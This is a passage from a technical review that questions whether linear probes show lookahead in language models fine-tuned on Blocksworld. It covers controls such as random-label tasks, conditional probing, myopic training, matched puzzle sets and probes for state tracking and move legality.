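| Last move under way (step 5) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Llama's score rises as the last step approaches, but so does the success rate of the rule, which ignores the order of the moves and improves only because fewer misplaced blocks remain. By step 5 only one block is misplaced, so comparing the current state with the goal is enough to give the answer, and both probes are less accurate than that comparison.

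A linear probe on the prompt cannot apply this rule, because finding the misplaced blocks takes more than a weighted sum of the words, so it might do worse than one in three. But a greedy model must also identify the misplaced blocks to choose its present move. If its activations represent which blocks are misplaced, a linear probe on those activations can predict later moves that the model has never computed.

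### What unique plans and solved puzzles leave out

Requiring a unique optimal plan excludes some of the most informative puzzles. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is A on D and C on B. A and C each sit on the other's destination, so one of them has to go to the table first. The agent can move A to the table, C onto B and then A onto D, or it can move C to the table, A onto D and then C onto B. Both plans take three moves, so the two first moves are equally good.

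In such a puzzle, the start and the goal don't determine which plan the model will write. If a probe could predict before step 1 that the model would finish with A onto D, it would be detecting something about the model that no planner could derive from the puzzle. That might be only a habit, such as always starting with the pile that comes first in the text, so the result would still need a baseline. Once the model has written "A" as its first answer, the rest of the plan follows from the current state and the goal, as before.

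The test set also excludes puzzles with less obvious ties. A block that makes a detour has to be put somewhere temporarily, and if two places work equally well, the puzzle has two optimal plans. The worked instance has only one optimal plan partly because it has so few blocks. If we added orange and purple blocks, each alone on the table at the start and in the goal, red could be put temporarily on either one, and the puzzle would no longer qualify for the test set.

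A six-block puzzle with a detour is therefore unlikely to have a unique plan unless there are very few places to put a block down. The test set may well have a disproportionate share of direct puzzles, in which every block goes straight to its final place and no lookahead is needed. This is uncertain because the uniqueness condition also excludes direct puzzles whose moves could be made in a different order, and Men and colleagues don't report how many puzzles of each kind remain.

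They then kept only puzzles that the models had solved, which removed nearly 40% of the hardest level. If the models failed mainly on detours, this would tilt the sample further towards easy cases. Filtering also removed a useful comparison between solved and failed puzzles. If a probe predicted the optimal later moves equally well on both, the information it relied on would clearly not be enough for the model to plan successfully, and might be no more than the description of the puzzle.

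In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used chess puzzles that the network could solve and that had a single best line of play at least three moves long. They also changed activations inside the network and measured the effect, so their conclusions don't depend only on whether the later moves are predictable.

### A "future" that was already in the text

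*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a target that seems to concern the future can easily turn out to be readable from the prompt. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, text descriptions of small graphs and had it choose between two branches. Sion tested whether the model's activations just before the answer represented the branch it was about to reject.

The original target was the last state on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, that state had the lowest reward, and the prompt gives the rewards, so a probe could have identified the "future" state from the lowest reward alone. Sion noticed this before measuring any activations and replaced the target with a state in the middle of the rejected branch.

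The new target could also be partly predicted without the model's activations. Sion tested pairs of related graphs and counted a success only if the prediction was right for both. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. Guessing would succeed on about 2.8%. The probe's low score partly reflects a weak probe, which couldn't reliably identify even labels stated in the prompt.

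A better probe reached 68.8% in exploratory tests, but a control reached 81.8% by identifying the state on the chosen branch and naming the other one. This worked because only two states were possible at that depth, one on each branch. If guessing had been the only baseline, the probe's result would look like strong evidence that the model represents the path it doesn't take. Sion concluded that accuracy on this target couldn't separate information about the rejected branch from information about the chosen one.

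This is a single-author preprint on one model, and its task is to detect a rejected path rather than a later move in a plan. But the same kind of elimination is possible in Blocksworld. If two misplaced blocks remain and no detour is needed, a probe that identifies the next block to move can also identify the last one by elimination.

### What 80 puzzles can show

Men and colleagues give no margins of error, so the intervals here are a fresh calculation from their published scores. For an accuracy of 0.51 on 80 puzzles, the standard error is

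√(0.51 × 0.49 / 80) ≈ 0.056,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.62. Guessing evenly among the six colours would give 0.17 (or 0.14 with "table" included), so chance can't explain the score. An accuracy of one third also lies outside the interval, but one half lies well inside it. The experiment therefore can't show that the probe does better than a rule that is right half the time. Vicuna's 0.38 at step 2 is compatible with a rule that is right a third of the time.

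The interval also doesn't account for the inflation from reporting the best probe. If 32 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 0.40, the best would score about 0.51 on average. The real inflation must be smaller because the layers overlap, but the true accuracy could still be below 0.40.

A linear probe has 4,096 weights for each possible answer but only 320 training puzzles, so it could fit even randomly shuffled answers perfectly, unless some of the saved vectors are weighted sums of others. High accuracy on the training puzzles is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode the answers.

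Training a probe on too few examples is more likely to lower its score on held-out puzzles than to raise it. Sion trained a probe to identify a state on the chosen branch that the prompt links directly to the chosen action. Its accuracy rose from 0.39 with about 218 training examples to 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. That probe had a different design and chose among twelve candidates, so the numbers don't transfer to Blocksworld. Still, the trend suggests that 320 puzzles may be too few to train a linear probe to find everything it could. The 0.51 score may therefore be an underestimate, even if other factors inflate it.

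### What is hardest to explain away

The scores for the fifth answer, the last block that the model lifts, are stronger evidence than the much-quoted 0.51. At step 1 they are 0.72 for Llama and 0.80 for Vicuna, with intervals of roughly 0.62 to 0.82 and 0.71 to 0.89 that don't account for the choice of probe. Picking at random among two or three misplaced blocks would be right between a third and half of the time. So the probes probably also have access to some information about the order of the moves.

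Comparing the start with the goal can still reveal the order of moves. The last block to move must have nothing on top of it in the goal, which rules out green in the worked instance and leaves red. In the printed example, white and gray both meet this condition, but gray starts underneath white, so gray must move later. Neither inference requires working through the plan, though both combine facts from different parts of the prompt.

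A weighted sum of the prompt's words would probably handle such combinations badly. A linear probe predicts the fifth answer well from only 320 training puzzles, which suggests that the network has already combined the initial state with the goal in a way that bears on later moves, rather than only copying the text. But a greedy planner also has to combine them, because its present move depends on which blocks are misplaced and which blocks sit on top of those. Men and colleagues did not train a probe on the initial state and goal combined in this way, which they would have needed to find out whether the activations hold anything more.

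## Which controls can separate lookahead from features that merely correlate with it?

No single control can separate lookahead from correlated features, because each rules out one alternative explanation but not the others. Training a probe on random labels measures how much it can memorise. Baselines measure how much of the probe's score could come from the puzzle alone. Matched puzzles, which keep the next move fixed while a later one changes, come closest to isolating lookahead. Nobody appears to have published any of these controls for later moves in Blocksworld, so the Blocksworld versions described here are designs without results.

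### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a probe can predict labels by memorising them. Their probes labelled each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

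A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. If we had looked only at accuracy on the real labels, we would have considered the two probes equally good evidence.

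In Blocksworld, the random label has to belong to something that recurs across puzzles. If every puzzle had its own random colour, a probe could not predict the colour for an unseen puzzle, and selectivity would just be accuracy above chance. One solution is to assign a random colour to each possible first move. Six blocks with six possible destinations each (five other blocks and the table) give 36 first moves, so 320 training puzzles would contain about nine examples of each. A probe that did well on this control could be identifying the first move and memorising the colour assigned to it.

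*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that suits Blocksworld better. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model when transplanted. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state occurs. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and trains a second probe on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

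The Blocksworld equivalent would shuffle the answers to step 5 among puzzles that share a first move. This preserves how often each answer follows that move, so a control probe trained on the shuffled answers can still use any correlation between the first move and step 5. The real probe's margin over this control measures what the activations contain about step 5 beyond what the first move predicts.

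Selectivity can't rule out that a probe infers its answer from the puzzle. A probe that found the last move by picking out the top block of the goal tower would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without detecting any lookahead. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, got 74.48% on a random-label task even though its other tests suggested that the method itself contributed little. Each word's random label is still a function of the word, which the activations contain. High accuracy on random labels may therefore come from the activations as much as from the probe.

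### Word embeddings and untrained networks

Another way to find out what the model contributes is to train the same probe on representations that involve no planning. The simplest are the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. At the blank in step 1, the last token is the same in every puzzle, so its embedding can't distinguish one puzzle from another. Averaging the embeddings of the whole prompt is hardly better, because each colour appears once in the initial state and once in the goal of every six-block puzzle, and the average loses their order. Sion included an average of this kind as a baseline for the graph experiments, and it scored zero. A fair version would join the embeddings end to end, with a fixed slot for each pile and height, so that the probe's input preserves each block's position.

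An untrained network is a stronger baseline, because even random weights mix information from different parts of the text. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. With a nonlinear probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher, at 97.1% to 97.0%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that ELMo's second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

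For Blocksworld, the original Llama-2-7b-chat would be a useful control alongside a network with random weights. It already encodes the colour words and the meaning of "on", but it hasn't been trained on optimal plans. If probes decoded later moves equally well before and after that training, their scores would have little to do with learning to plan. Higher scores after training would show that the model had learned something relevant to later moves, but learning a good greedy rule would also raise them.

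### The surplus over known facts

A more direct approach is to give the probe everything that a model without lookahead would need, then measure what the activations add. Hewitt and colleagues showed that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the accuracy of a probe on the activations alone can mislead. If the activations contain only the part of the answer that the baseline misses, that probe might score lower than the baseline, and the difference would be negative even though the activations hold something new.

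Their method, conditional probing, trains two probes. One receives the baseline facts B joined to the activations h, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros:

surplus = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is the probe's performance on held-out examples. In the language model RoBERTa, simply subtracting the baseline's performance suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the higher layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself faded, and the rest persisted much deeper into the network.

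In Blocksworld, B would list which statements are true in the current state, which are true in the goal, and which block the model is about to lift. A linear probe would predict better from activations than from B even if the model were greedy, because a greedy model also has to compare the current state with the goal, and a weighted sum of the separate facts in B can't make that comparison. Higher accuracy from activations therefore isn't enough to show lookahead.

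The remedy is to add such comparisons to B: which blocks are misplaced, which are in their own way, and which could go straight to their final places. The surplus should shrink as the list grows, and whatever remains is a better candidate for lookahead. But no list is conclusive, and the result always depends on which facts the researcher includes. A short list leaves some greedy features unaccounted for, while a complete one reduces the surplus to zero even for a model that does look ahead, because the puzzle determines the plan.

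Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, show how to make such a measurement more convincing. They gave six language models long sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a letter at each move. An ideal observer of the letters would keep a belief state, the probability of each unseen state given everything so far. The probabilities of the next letter, p, follow from the belief state η through a fixed matrix M:

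p = ηM.

The reverse doesn't always hold, since two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next letter but imply different letters later. Linear probes recovered the belief states well in all six models. Their best R², the share of variation explained, was between 0.83 and 0.99 across the 40 processes. Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states scored very low.

However, a model might represent only the next-letter probabilities, and the probe might compute the belief state from them. Balcells and colleagues therefore also predicted the belief states from the true next-letter probabilities and measured how much better the activations did. They could calculate the expected surplus for each process in advance. In one family of processes, called Mess3, the matrix can be inverted, so the next-letter probabilities already determine the belief state. No surplus is possible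 there, and the activations showed none. Across most of the other processes, the measured surplus rose and fell with the predicted one. The evidence was mixed for one family, Arch, where the activations sometimes did slightly worse than the next-letter probabilities.

A belief state summarises the past, so the study isn't evidence of lookahead, but its practice of including cases where the surplus must be zero also applies to Blocksworld. When only one block is misplaced, the facts in B already determine the last destination. If the activations still seemed to add something there, the measurement would be faulty, perhaps because the larger probe had overfitted.

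### Probes of different sizes

Varying a probe's capacity shows how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10. Its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and the one with a hidden layer 92.3%, so a small probe may miss information that is present.

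A linear probe for later moves has only six or seven outputs, so it can combine only six or seven weighted sums. Researchers could restrict it further by penalising large weights or training on fewer puzzles, and could enlarge it by adding hidden layers. The grid-world study varied the depth of its probes in a similar way. Researchers could then plot accuracy against capacity for probes on the raw puzzle facts and for probes on the activations. If a linear probe on the activations matched a two-layer probe on the facts, the transformer would have done roughly two layers' worth of the computation. But researchers couldn't tell from the curves whether that computation was planning or the comparison of start and goal that greedy choice requires.

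### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The activations may still contain information about later moves that these baselines can't explain. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will be useful for later tokens, even if it is irrelevant to the current one. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the current token and that also happen to help with later ones. In Blocksworld, a list of misplaced blocks would be a breadcrumb.

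Their test removes the training signal that rewards pre-caching. Let θ_i stand for the model's weights as used at position i, and ℓ_j for its error at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j > i reward computation at position i for reducing the error at a later position j. Myopic training keeps only the terms with j = i, so the model can still use whatever earlier positions contain, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for later use. The myopia gap is the amount by which this model's error exceeds an ordinary model's.

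Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers x_n. At each position the correct output is either x_n or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x_n) at position n doesn't help with the output there, but it means later positions don't have to compute ten sines at once. Small transformers with ordinary training learned to do this, with scaled errors between 0.003 and 0.096. With myopic training the errors were between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

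Linear probes confirmed the mechanism by recovering sin(10x_n) after the first layer. Because x and sin(10x) have almost no correlation (below 10⁻²⁰), a linear probe can't compute the sine from the input, so the network must have computed it.

On ordinary text, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs. In a second family of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew. The seven-billion-parameter models that Men and colleagues probed are larger than any of these, so they may do some pre-caching.

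The same comparison would work on Blocksworld. Researchers could train two small transformers from scratch on the same plans, one ordinarily and one myopically, and apply the same probes to both. Starting from a pretrained model would make the comparison harder to interpret, since that model may already have learned to pre-cache. If the probes decoded later moves equally well from both models, that wouldn't be evidence that the ordinary model prepares for later steps.

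However, this test is limited because pre-caching differs from lookahead. A planner that works out its third move to choose its first uses that information immediately, so by Wu and colleagues' definition it leaves breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. Myopic training would still reward this computation, because a correct first move lowers the error at the first blank. A model that looks ahead could therefore have a small myopia gap. A large gap would show that the model computes information for later answers, but not that those answers influence the present one.

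### Measuring shared information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) avoid probes altogether. They object that a probe is itself a trained model, so its score mixes what the probe has learned with what the original model represents. The score also depends on how complicated the target is. In simple cases where they knew the true amount of information, probe-based measures didn't necessarily track that amount.

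Their method compresses a set of activations into a single code from a fixed list, using a network trained to reconstruct the activations from the code. They compress all the activations from before the model writes anything into one code, Z_A, and the final-layer state from which it later produces a certain token into another, Z_B. They then calculate the mutual information, I(Z_A; Z_B), by counting how often the codes occur together. Its absolute value depends on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, so they compare values only within one experiment.

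The planning horizon depended on the task. In path-finding, the shared information remained comparatively high over all four intermediate nodes of the longer paths, unlike in the artificial grammar. Training models to predict several tokens at once made little consistent difference.

They also tested for information about branches the model didn't take. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. On short paths, a model with standard training shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, where it solved only 60% of the puzzles, the ratio fell to 1.45.

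This method removes the supervised probe but leaves the puzzle as a common cause. In Blocksworld with a unique plan and the correct earlier answers supplied, the prompt x determines both codes. Once we know x, neither code can add anything about the other, so

I(Z_A; Z_B | x) = 0.

Mutual information can show that early and late computation are related, but not that the model computed the later steps early, because all the information the codes share could come from the puzzle. The comparison with decoys raises a similar doubt, since the prompt connects the unused correct path, but not the decoy, to the start and the goal.

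### "Before the Choice" and its matched worlds

Matched examples control for a common cause by holding part of it fixed. Sion's preprint on rejected branches is the most careful attempt at this so far, but it also shows how much can go wrong.

Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the probe and the success criterion before examining the test data. Sion then ran the analysis once, on 4,800 graphs from 300 families. To succeed, the probe had to beat four baselines, with the whole 95% interval for each difference above zero. It beat only the average of the prompt's embeddings. It did no better than a probe trained on scrambled targets, and it did worse than the baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice, with an interval for the difference from −0.220 to −0.129.

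Sion then redesigned the graphs so that the rejected branch splits into two chains of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, because the original target could be found by elimination. Each graph has a twin in which the two chains swap roles, while the chosen branch, the model's choice and the names of the candidates stay the same. The probe must identify which of the two candidates leads to the reward.

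It does so by comparing the activation just before the model's answer with the activations where the prompt names the two candidates. Sion put the swapped rules after both names. Because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, the candidates' activations had to be the same in both twins, and Sion confirmed that they were bit-for-bit identical.

Any decoder that receives only the model's choice, the candidate names and the candidates' activations has the same input in both twins, so it gives the same answer in both. The correct answer differs between the twins, so the decoder is right in at most one, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. A decoder that guesses at random has the same limit on average. A probe that reliably scores above 0.5 must therefore be using the activation just before the answer.

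Sion also had to change the statistical test. The original plan was to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both twins, with 0.25 as the chance level. But a decoder that always gives the twins opposite answers, without knowing which answer belongs to which twin, is right on both half the time. In simulations, such a decoder passed the planned test every time. Sion instead compared accuracy on individual graphs with a chance level of 0.5 and calculated significance across families.

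The first run was inconclusive because the probe also failed a sensitivity check. Its accuracy at identifying a state on the chosen branch was only about half the required 80%. With more training data, it eventually reached 88.6% on that check and 75.6% at identifying how the chosen branch continued. Its accuracy for the rejected branch was 52.1% (p = 0.18), with an interval from 48.0% to 55.7%, which did not detectably exceed the limit.

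This null result doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the rejected branch. The sensitivity checks concern the chosen branch, and the model may represent the two branches differently. Sion used one type of probe at one position, in a layer selected because the chosen state was readable there. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it. When the swapped rules came before the candidates' names, accuracy rose to 0.703. That result is exploratory, but it means some information about the rejected branch was available in that arrangement of the task.

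The null result is weak evidence about Blocksworld, because a model there has to write its later moves, whereas it may have no use for a path it rejects. A positive result would also have been limited evidence of lookahead, because the twins' prompts differ and a model could detect that difference without simulating either path.

### A matched set of Blocksworld puzzles

When optimal plans are unique, two puzzles with the same current state and goal also have the same later moves. A matched pair whose later moves differ can therefore share the current state and the next move, but its goals must differ, and a probe might rely on that difference in the text. Adding a second pair with the same two goals and another starting state prevents this.

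| Start (green stands alone) | Goal | Optimal moves | Second block lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| red on blue on yellow | red on green on blue on yellow | red to table, green to blue, red to green | green |
| red on blue on yellow | red on green on yellow on blue | red to table, blue to table, yellow to blue, green to yellow, red to green | blue |
| red on yellow on blue | red on green on yellow on blue | red to table, green to yellow, red to green | green |
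| red on yellow on blue | red on green on blue on yellow | red to table, yellow to table, blue to yellow, green to blue, red to green | yellow |

Each of the four plans is the only optimal one for its problem, and all of them begin by moving red to the table. Just before the model fills the first blank, the probe has to predict whether the second block lifted will be green. Green will be second if blue and yellow are already in the right order. Otherwise, the model has to take them apart first.

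A decoder that receives only the start and the first move can't exceed 0.5, by the same argument as in Sion's proof. Neither can a decoder that receives only the goal, since each goal leads to green from one start and to another colour from the other. Even a linear probe on the complete prompt has a limit. Such a probe adds a score for the start (u₁ or u₂) to a score for the goal (v₁ or v₂) and answers "green" if the total is positive. To be right on all four puzzles it would need

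u₁ + v₁ > 0, u₂ + v₂ > 0, u₁ + v₂ < 0, u₂ + v₁ < 0.

The first two conditions make u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ positive and the last two make it negative. At least one answer must therefore be wrong, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed 0.75.

With six colours there are 180 such sets, or 720 puzzles. Each set should go entirely to training or entirely to testing, so that the probe can't learn from one member of a set and be tested on another. The model would need training on longer plans than Men and colleagues used, because half of these puzzles have ten blanks. Probing again at step 3, where the model is about to write the answer, would check whether the probe is sensitive enough. An untrained network should go through the same procedure, since random weights can also combine the start with the goal.

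If a linear probe clearly exceeded 0.75 at step 1 on the trained model but not on the untrained network, the trained model would have compared the order of blue and yellow in the start with their order in the goal. The first move is the same either way, so the model doesn't need that comparison to choose it. It might still make the comparison because the same weights have to handle other puzzles in which the comparison does affect the first move. A myopically trained copy that scored equally well would favour that explanation.

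The design also can't distinguish "green comes next" from "blue and yellow are in the right order" or "the plan is short", because the three always coincide. Since red goes to the table in all four puzzles, a high score would show that the model had information about its second move in advance, but not that it used this information to choose its first. Testing whether it did requires an intervention on puzzles where the first move depends on what comes later.

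## Do these models track where the blocks are and which moves are legal?

In a study published in June 2026, Emami and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on Blocksworld hold enough information about the current state for a linear probe to tell legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly. They found weaker evidence that the models keep a full record of where every block sits. By contrast, some small transformers trained from scratch choose good moves without tracking any blocks, and others judge whether moves are legal without choosing any.

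A probe could predict a model's future moves because the model tracks the current state, even if the model doesn't look ahead. But lookahead also requires state tracking, so evidence of state tracking alone doesn't count for or against lookahead. It does indicate how much information was available to the probe.

### Optimal plans and random walks

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open Google model, to write whole plans for puzzles with three to five blocks. The prompt lists the statements that are true in the goal and in the initial state. The model has to write every action itself instead of filling in blanks. A GPT-2-sized transformer trained from scratch and a fine-tuned Llama 3 both struggled to perform reasonably well on the same data.

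The study compares three kinds of training plan. The "optimal" plans came from Fast Downward, a conventional planner, although it is unclear from the description whether all of them are as short as possible. For the random walks, a program took up to five random legal actions and used the resulting arrangement as the goal. These plans always reach the goal, but they may take unnecessary steps or undo earlier ones. The third kind was a random walk that never returns to an arrangement it has already visited, so it explores more of the puzzle. All three training sets had the same number of plans, about 22,000.

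The table gives averages over three training runs. A plan counts as legal if it contains no illegal action.

| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Legal actions all ranked above illegal ones, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Plan legal, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks | Plan legal, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 58% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% | 0% | 4% |
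| Optimal | 100% | 9% | 59% | 64% | 6% | 10% |

All three models solve nearly all of the 166 test puzzles of the size they trained on, so differences in skill can't explain the large differences in the ranking column.

### Judging a displayed action

To test whether the model represents which actions are legal, Emami and colleagues had it write a plan. They then cut the plan off at a random step and appended each possible next action, legal or not, to make a separate version. They ran the model on each version and averaged its hidden states over the tokens of the appended action. A linear probe for each layer then predicted whether that action was legal.

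With five blocks there are 50 possible actions: five pick-ups, five put-downs, 20 stacks and 20 unstacks. At most five are legal at any time. If the hand is empty, the agent can lift only the top block of each pile. If it is holding a block, it can put that block on the table or on one of at most four piles. At least 90% of the labels are therefore "illegal", which makes accuracy a poor measure. If four actions are legal and a probe labels six as legal, including those four, its accuracy is 96%, but only two thirds of the actions it labels legal are legal (precision P = 0.67). It finds every legal action (recall R = 1), so its F1 is 2PR / (P + R) = 0.80.

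The validity probes reached an F1 of about 1.0 by the middle layers, regardless of which plans the model was trained on. Training the model to write out the new arrangement after each action made no significant difference to these scores.

Emami and colleagues report no score for the original Gemma model or for a probe on the text alone, but we can calculate the score of a shallow rule. When the hand is full, the rule labels an action legal if it places the block that the previous action lifted. In a five-block puzzle where the other four blocks are in two piles, the rule labels five actions legal, of which three are, for an F1 of 0.75. The rule doesn't depend on where the other blocks are. A score near 1.0 requires more information, such as which blocks are clear, so the probes do seem to detect real information about the current state.

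Some of the test cases are easier than they sound, though. When the random cut comes before the first action, the current state is the initial state, which the prompt describes in full. In a plan of four actions, this happens about a quarter of the time. The other cuts come at most a few actions later, so the scores provide little evidence about tracking over long plans.

### Why legality is not lookahead

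Whether an action is legal doesn't depend on the goal. In the worked instance, red starts on blue and green starts on yellow. Lifting red and lifting green are both legal first actions, so a perfect validity probe would give them the same label, even though only lifting red leads to the optimal plan.

The probe also reads hidden states when the action is already in the text, so the model only has to compare the action with the current state, without thinking of it or anticipating it. A test closer to lookahead would check whether the activations encode, before red moves, that green will be able to go onto blue after red moves. Emami and colleagues didn't test this.

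### Which block is on which

The second set of probes predicts whether each statement about the blocks is true after the displayed action. The results cover only the models trained on ordinary random walks. The probe for whether the hand is empty was almost perfect, and most of the others did well. The probes for on(x, y), which states that block x is on block y, did poorly. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models only partially recover the rules and states of the puzzle.

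They observe that statements about fewer objects are easier to predict, and suggest that label balance may explain this. The hand is empty about half the time, so a probe that always answered "empty" would have an F1 of about 0.67. In a five-block puzzle, at most four of the 20 on(x, y) statements can be true at once, so a probe that always answered "true" would have an F1 of at most 0.33.

There is probably a simpler reason too. The hand is always empty after "put-down" or "stack" and always full after "pick-up" or "unstack", and the probe receives hidden states from the tokens that spell out the verb, so it can get a perfect score by recognising four words. It can identify the block in the hand in a similar way, since the action names it. The probes do worst on the on(x, y) statements, which mostly concern blocks that the displayed action doesn't mention and are therefore the real test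 of whether the model remembers the arrangement.

Even this failure is hard to interpret. The stated dataset size implies one example per test plan for each statement, which would leave about 133 for training and 33 for testing. For a statement such as "red is on blue", only a handful of the 33 would be positive. A probe with so few positive examples could easily miss information that is there. Men and colleagues' state probes had more than twice as many training puzzles.

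The validity probes are also a reason to doubt that the information is missing. Unstacking red from blue is legal only if red is on blue, so a probe that separates legal unstack actions from illegal ones must have access to that information, at least when the text names the two blocks. But the model may look up the relation between red and blue when an action mentions them, without storing the full arrangement in each hidden state. If so, "the model tracks the state" is too strong, and a future-move probe at another position would have less information to use than the validity scores suggest.

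### Checking legality by counting

A transformer can look up a fact of this kind without replaying the plan step by step. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, analyse "well-formed" planning problems, in which every effect of an action really changes something: an action never adds a statement that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Blocksworld's four actions satisfy this condition. Additions and deletions of a statement p must then alternate, so after any number of legal actions

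[p is true] = [p was true initially] + (actions that added p) − (actions that deleted p),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if not.

In the worked instance, clear(blue) starts at 0. Lifting red off blue adds 1, and putting green on blue subtracts 1, so blue is covered again. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Attention can compute such counts by spreading its weight evenly over the earlier text, without working out each intermediate arrangement in turn.

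Sarrof and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about training, transformers can learn to check plans of this kind and generalise to plans longer than those in training. They also construct planning problems outside this class on which they expect transformers to fail. Their proof concerns what a transformer can learn, so it doesn't establish that Gemma counts in this way. But it means that near-perfect validity scores are weak evidence of step-by-step simulation, the part of state tracking that lookahead would most plausibly reuse.

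### The model's own probabilities

Emami and colleagues also tested legality without a probe. They ranked all the appended actions by the average log probability the model assigned to their tokens, and counted a test plan as a success only if every legal action ranked above every illegal one. The success rate was 80% for the model trained on random walks, 36% for the one trained on cycle-free walks and 9% for the one trained on optimal plans.

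The validity probes did just as well on the last two models, so the low scores don't show that these models are worse at recognising legal actions. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in its training plans. In an optimal plan that is one good action, so training doesn't push the model to give a legal but pointless action a higher probability than an illegal one. The model trained on optimal plans gave negligible probability to everything except the action it went on to write.

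Cycle-free walks create a subtler version of the same problem. In Blocksworld, it is always legal to undo the last action, for instance by putting a block back where it was, but a cycle-free walk never does this. So at every step after the first, the model has to rank at least one legal action above all the illegal ones even though that action never came next in training.

Men and colleagues also trained their models on optimal plans. The ranking results suggest that the activations of such models may contain plenty of information about available moves that barely shows in their output. Some of it could help a probe predict later moves, since a block that is free to move now but isn't chosen may well be the one the model moves next.

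### More blocks than in training

A model that plans by applying general rules about blocks should still be able to solve puzzles when a sixth block is added. Emami and colleagues tested this on 261 puzzles with six to ten blocks. The models trained on optimal plans and cycle-free walks solved more than half of the six-block puzzles on average, but almost none of the ten-block puzzles. The model trained on random walks solved none of the 261. The validity probes still did well on all three models.

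With six blocks, 72% of the random-walk model's plans were legal from beginning to end, but none reached the goal. Information about legality is therefore not enough for planning, and detecting it with a probe doesn't show whether a model is working toward the goal or only making legal moves.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from the collapse. The random walks had at most five actions, while any puzzle that needs three moves takes six actions, so the model faced longer plans as well as more blocks. The probing analysis also excludes plans that contain an illegal action. If this was true for the larger puzzles too, the probes were tested only on plans that contained only legal actions. With ten blocks, those made up 10% of plans or fewer for two of the three models. Emami and colleagues suggest examining the last legal step of a failed plan next, which would show whether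 the information about legality disappears before the model makes its mistake.

The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the information their probes found causally affects the actions the model writes. They had hoped that success on larger puzzles would be indirect evidence that it does. But the probes could still decode whether moves were valid when the model failed to plan, so the results provide little support for a causal link.

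### Choosing moves from two tables

A transformer can solve a small version of Blocksworld without tracking any blocks if every arrangement has its own token. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as finding a path through a graph. For four blocks, the graph has 73 nodes, one for each arrangement, and links connect arrangements that are one move apart. The model receives a start and a target and writes each arrangement along the path, so the last token in the text is always the current state.

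The transformers were trained on 50,000 paths that covered 80% of the possible start-target pairs, and tested on the rest. A transformer with one layer and one attention head reached nearly 100% accuracy, even when each hidden state had only 30 numbers.

Such a model has very little room for simulating later moves. When it chose the next arrangement, almost all of its attention went to the target. Wang and colleagues show that the score it gives to each candidate k is then roughly the sum of two stored numbers,

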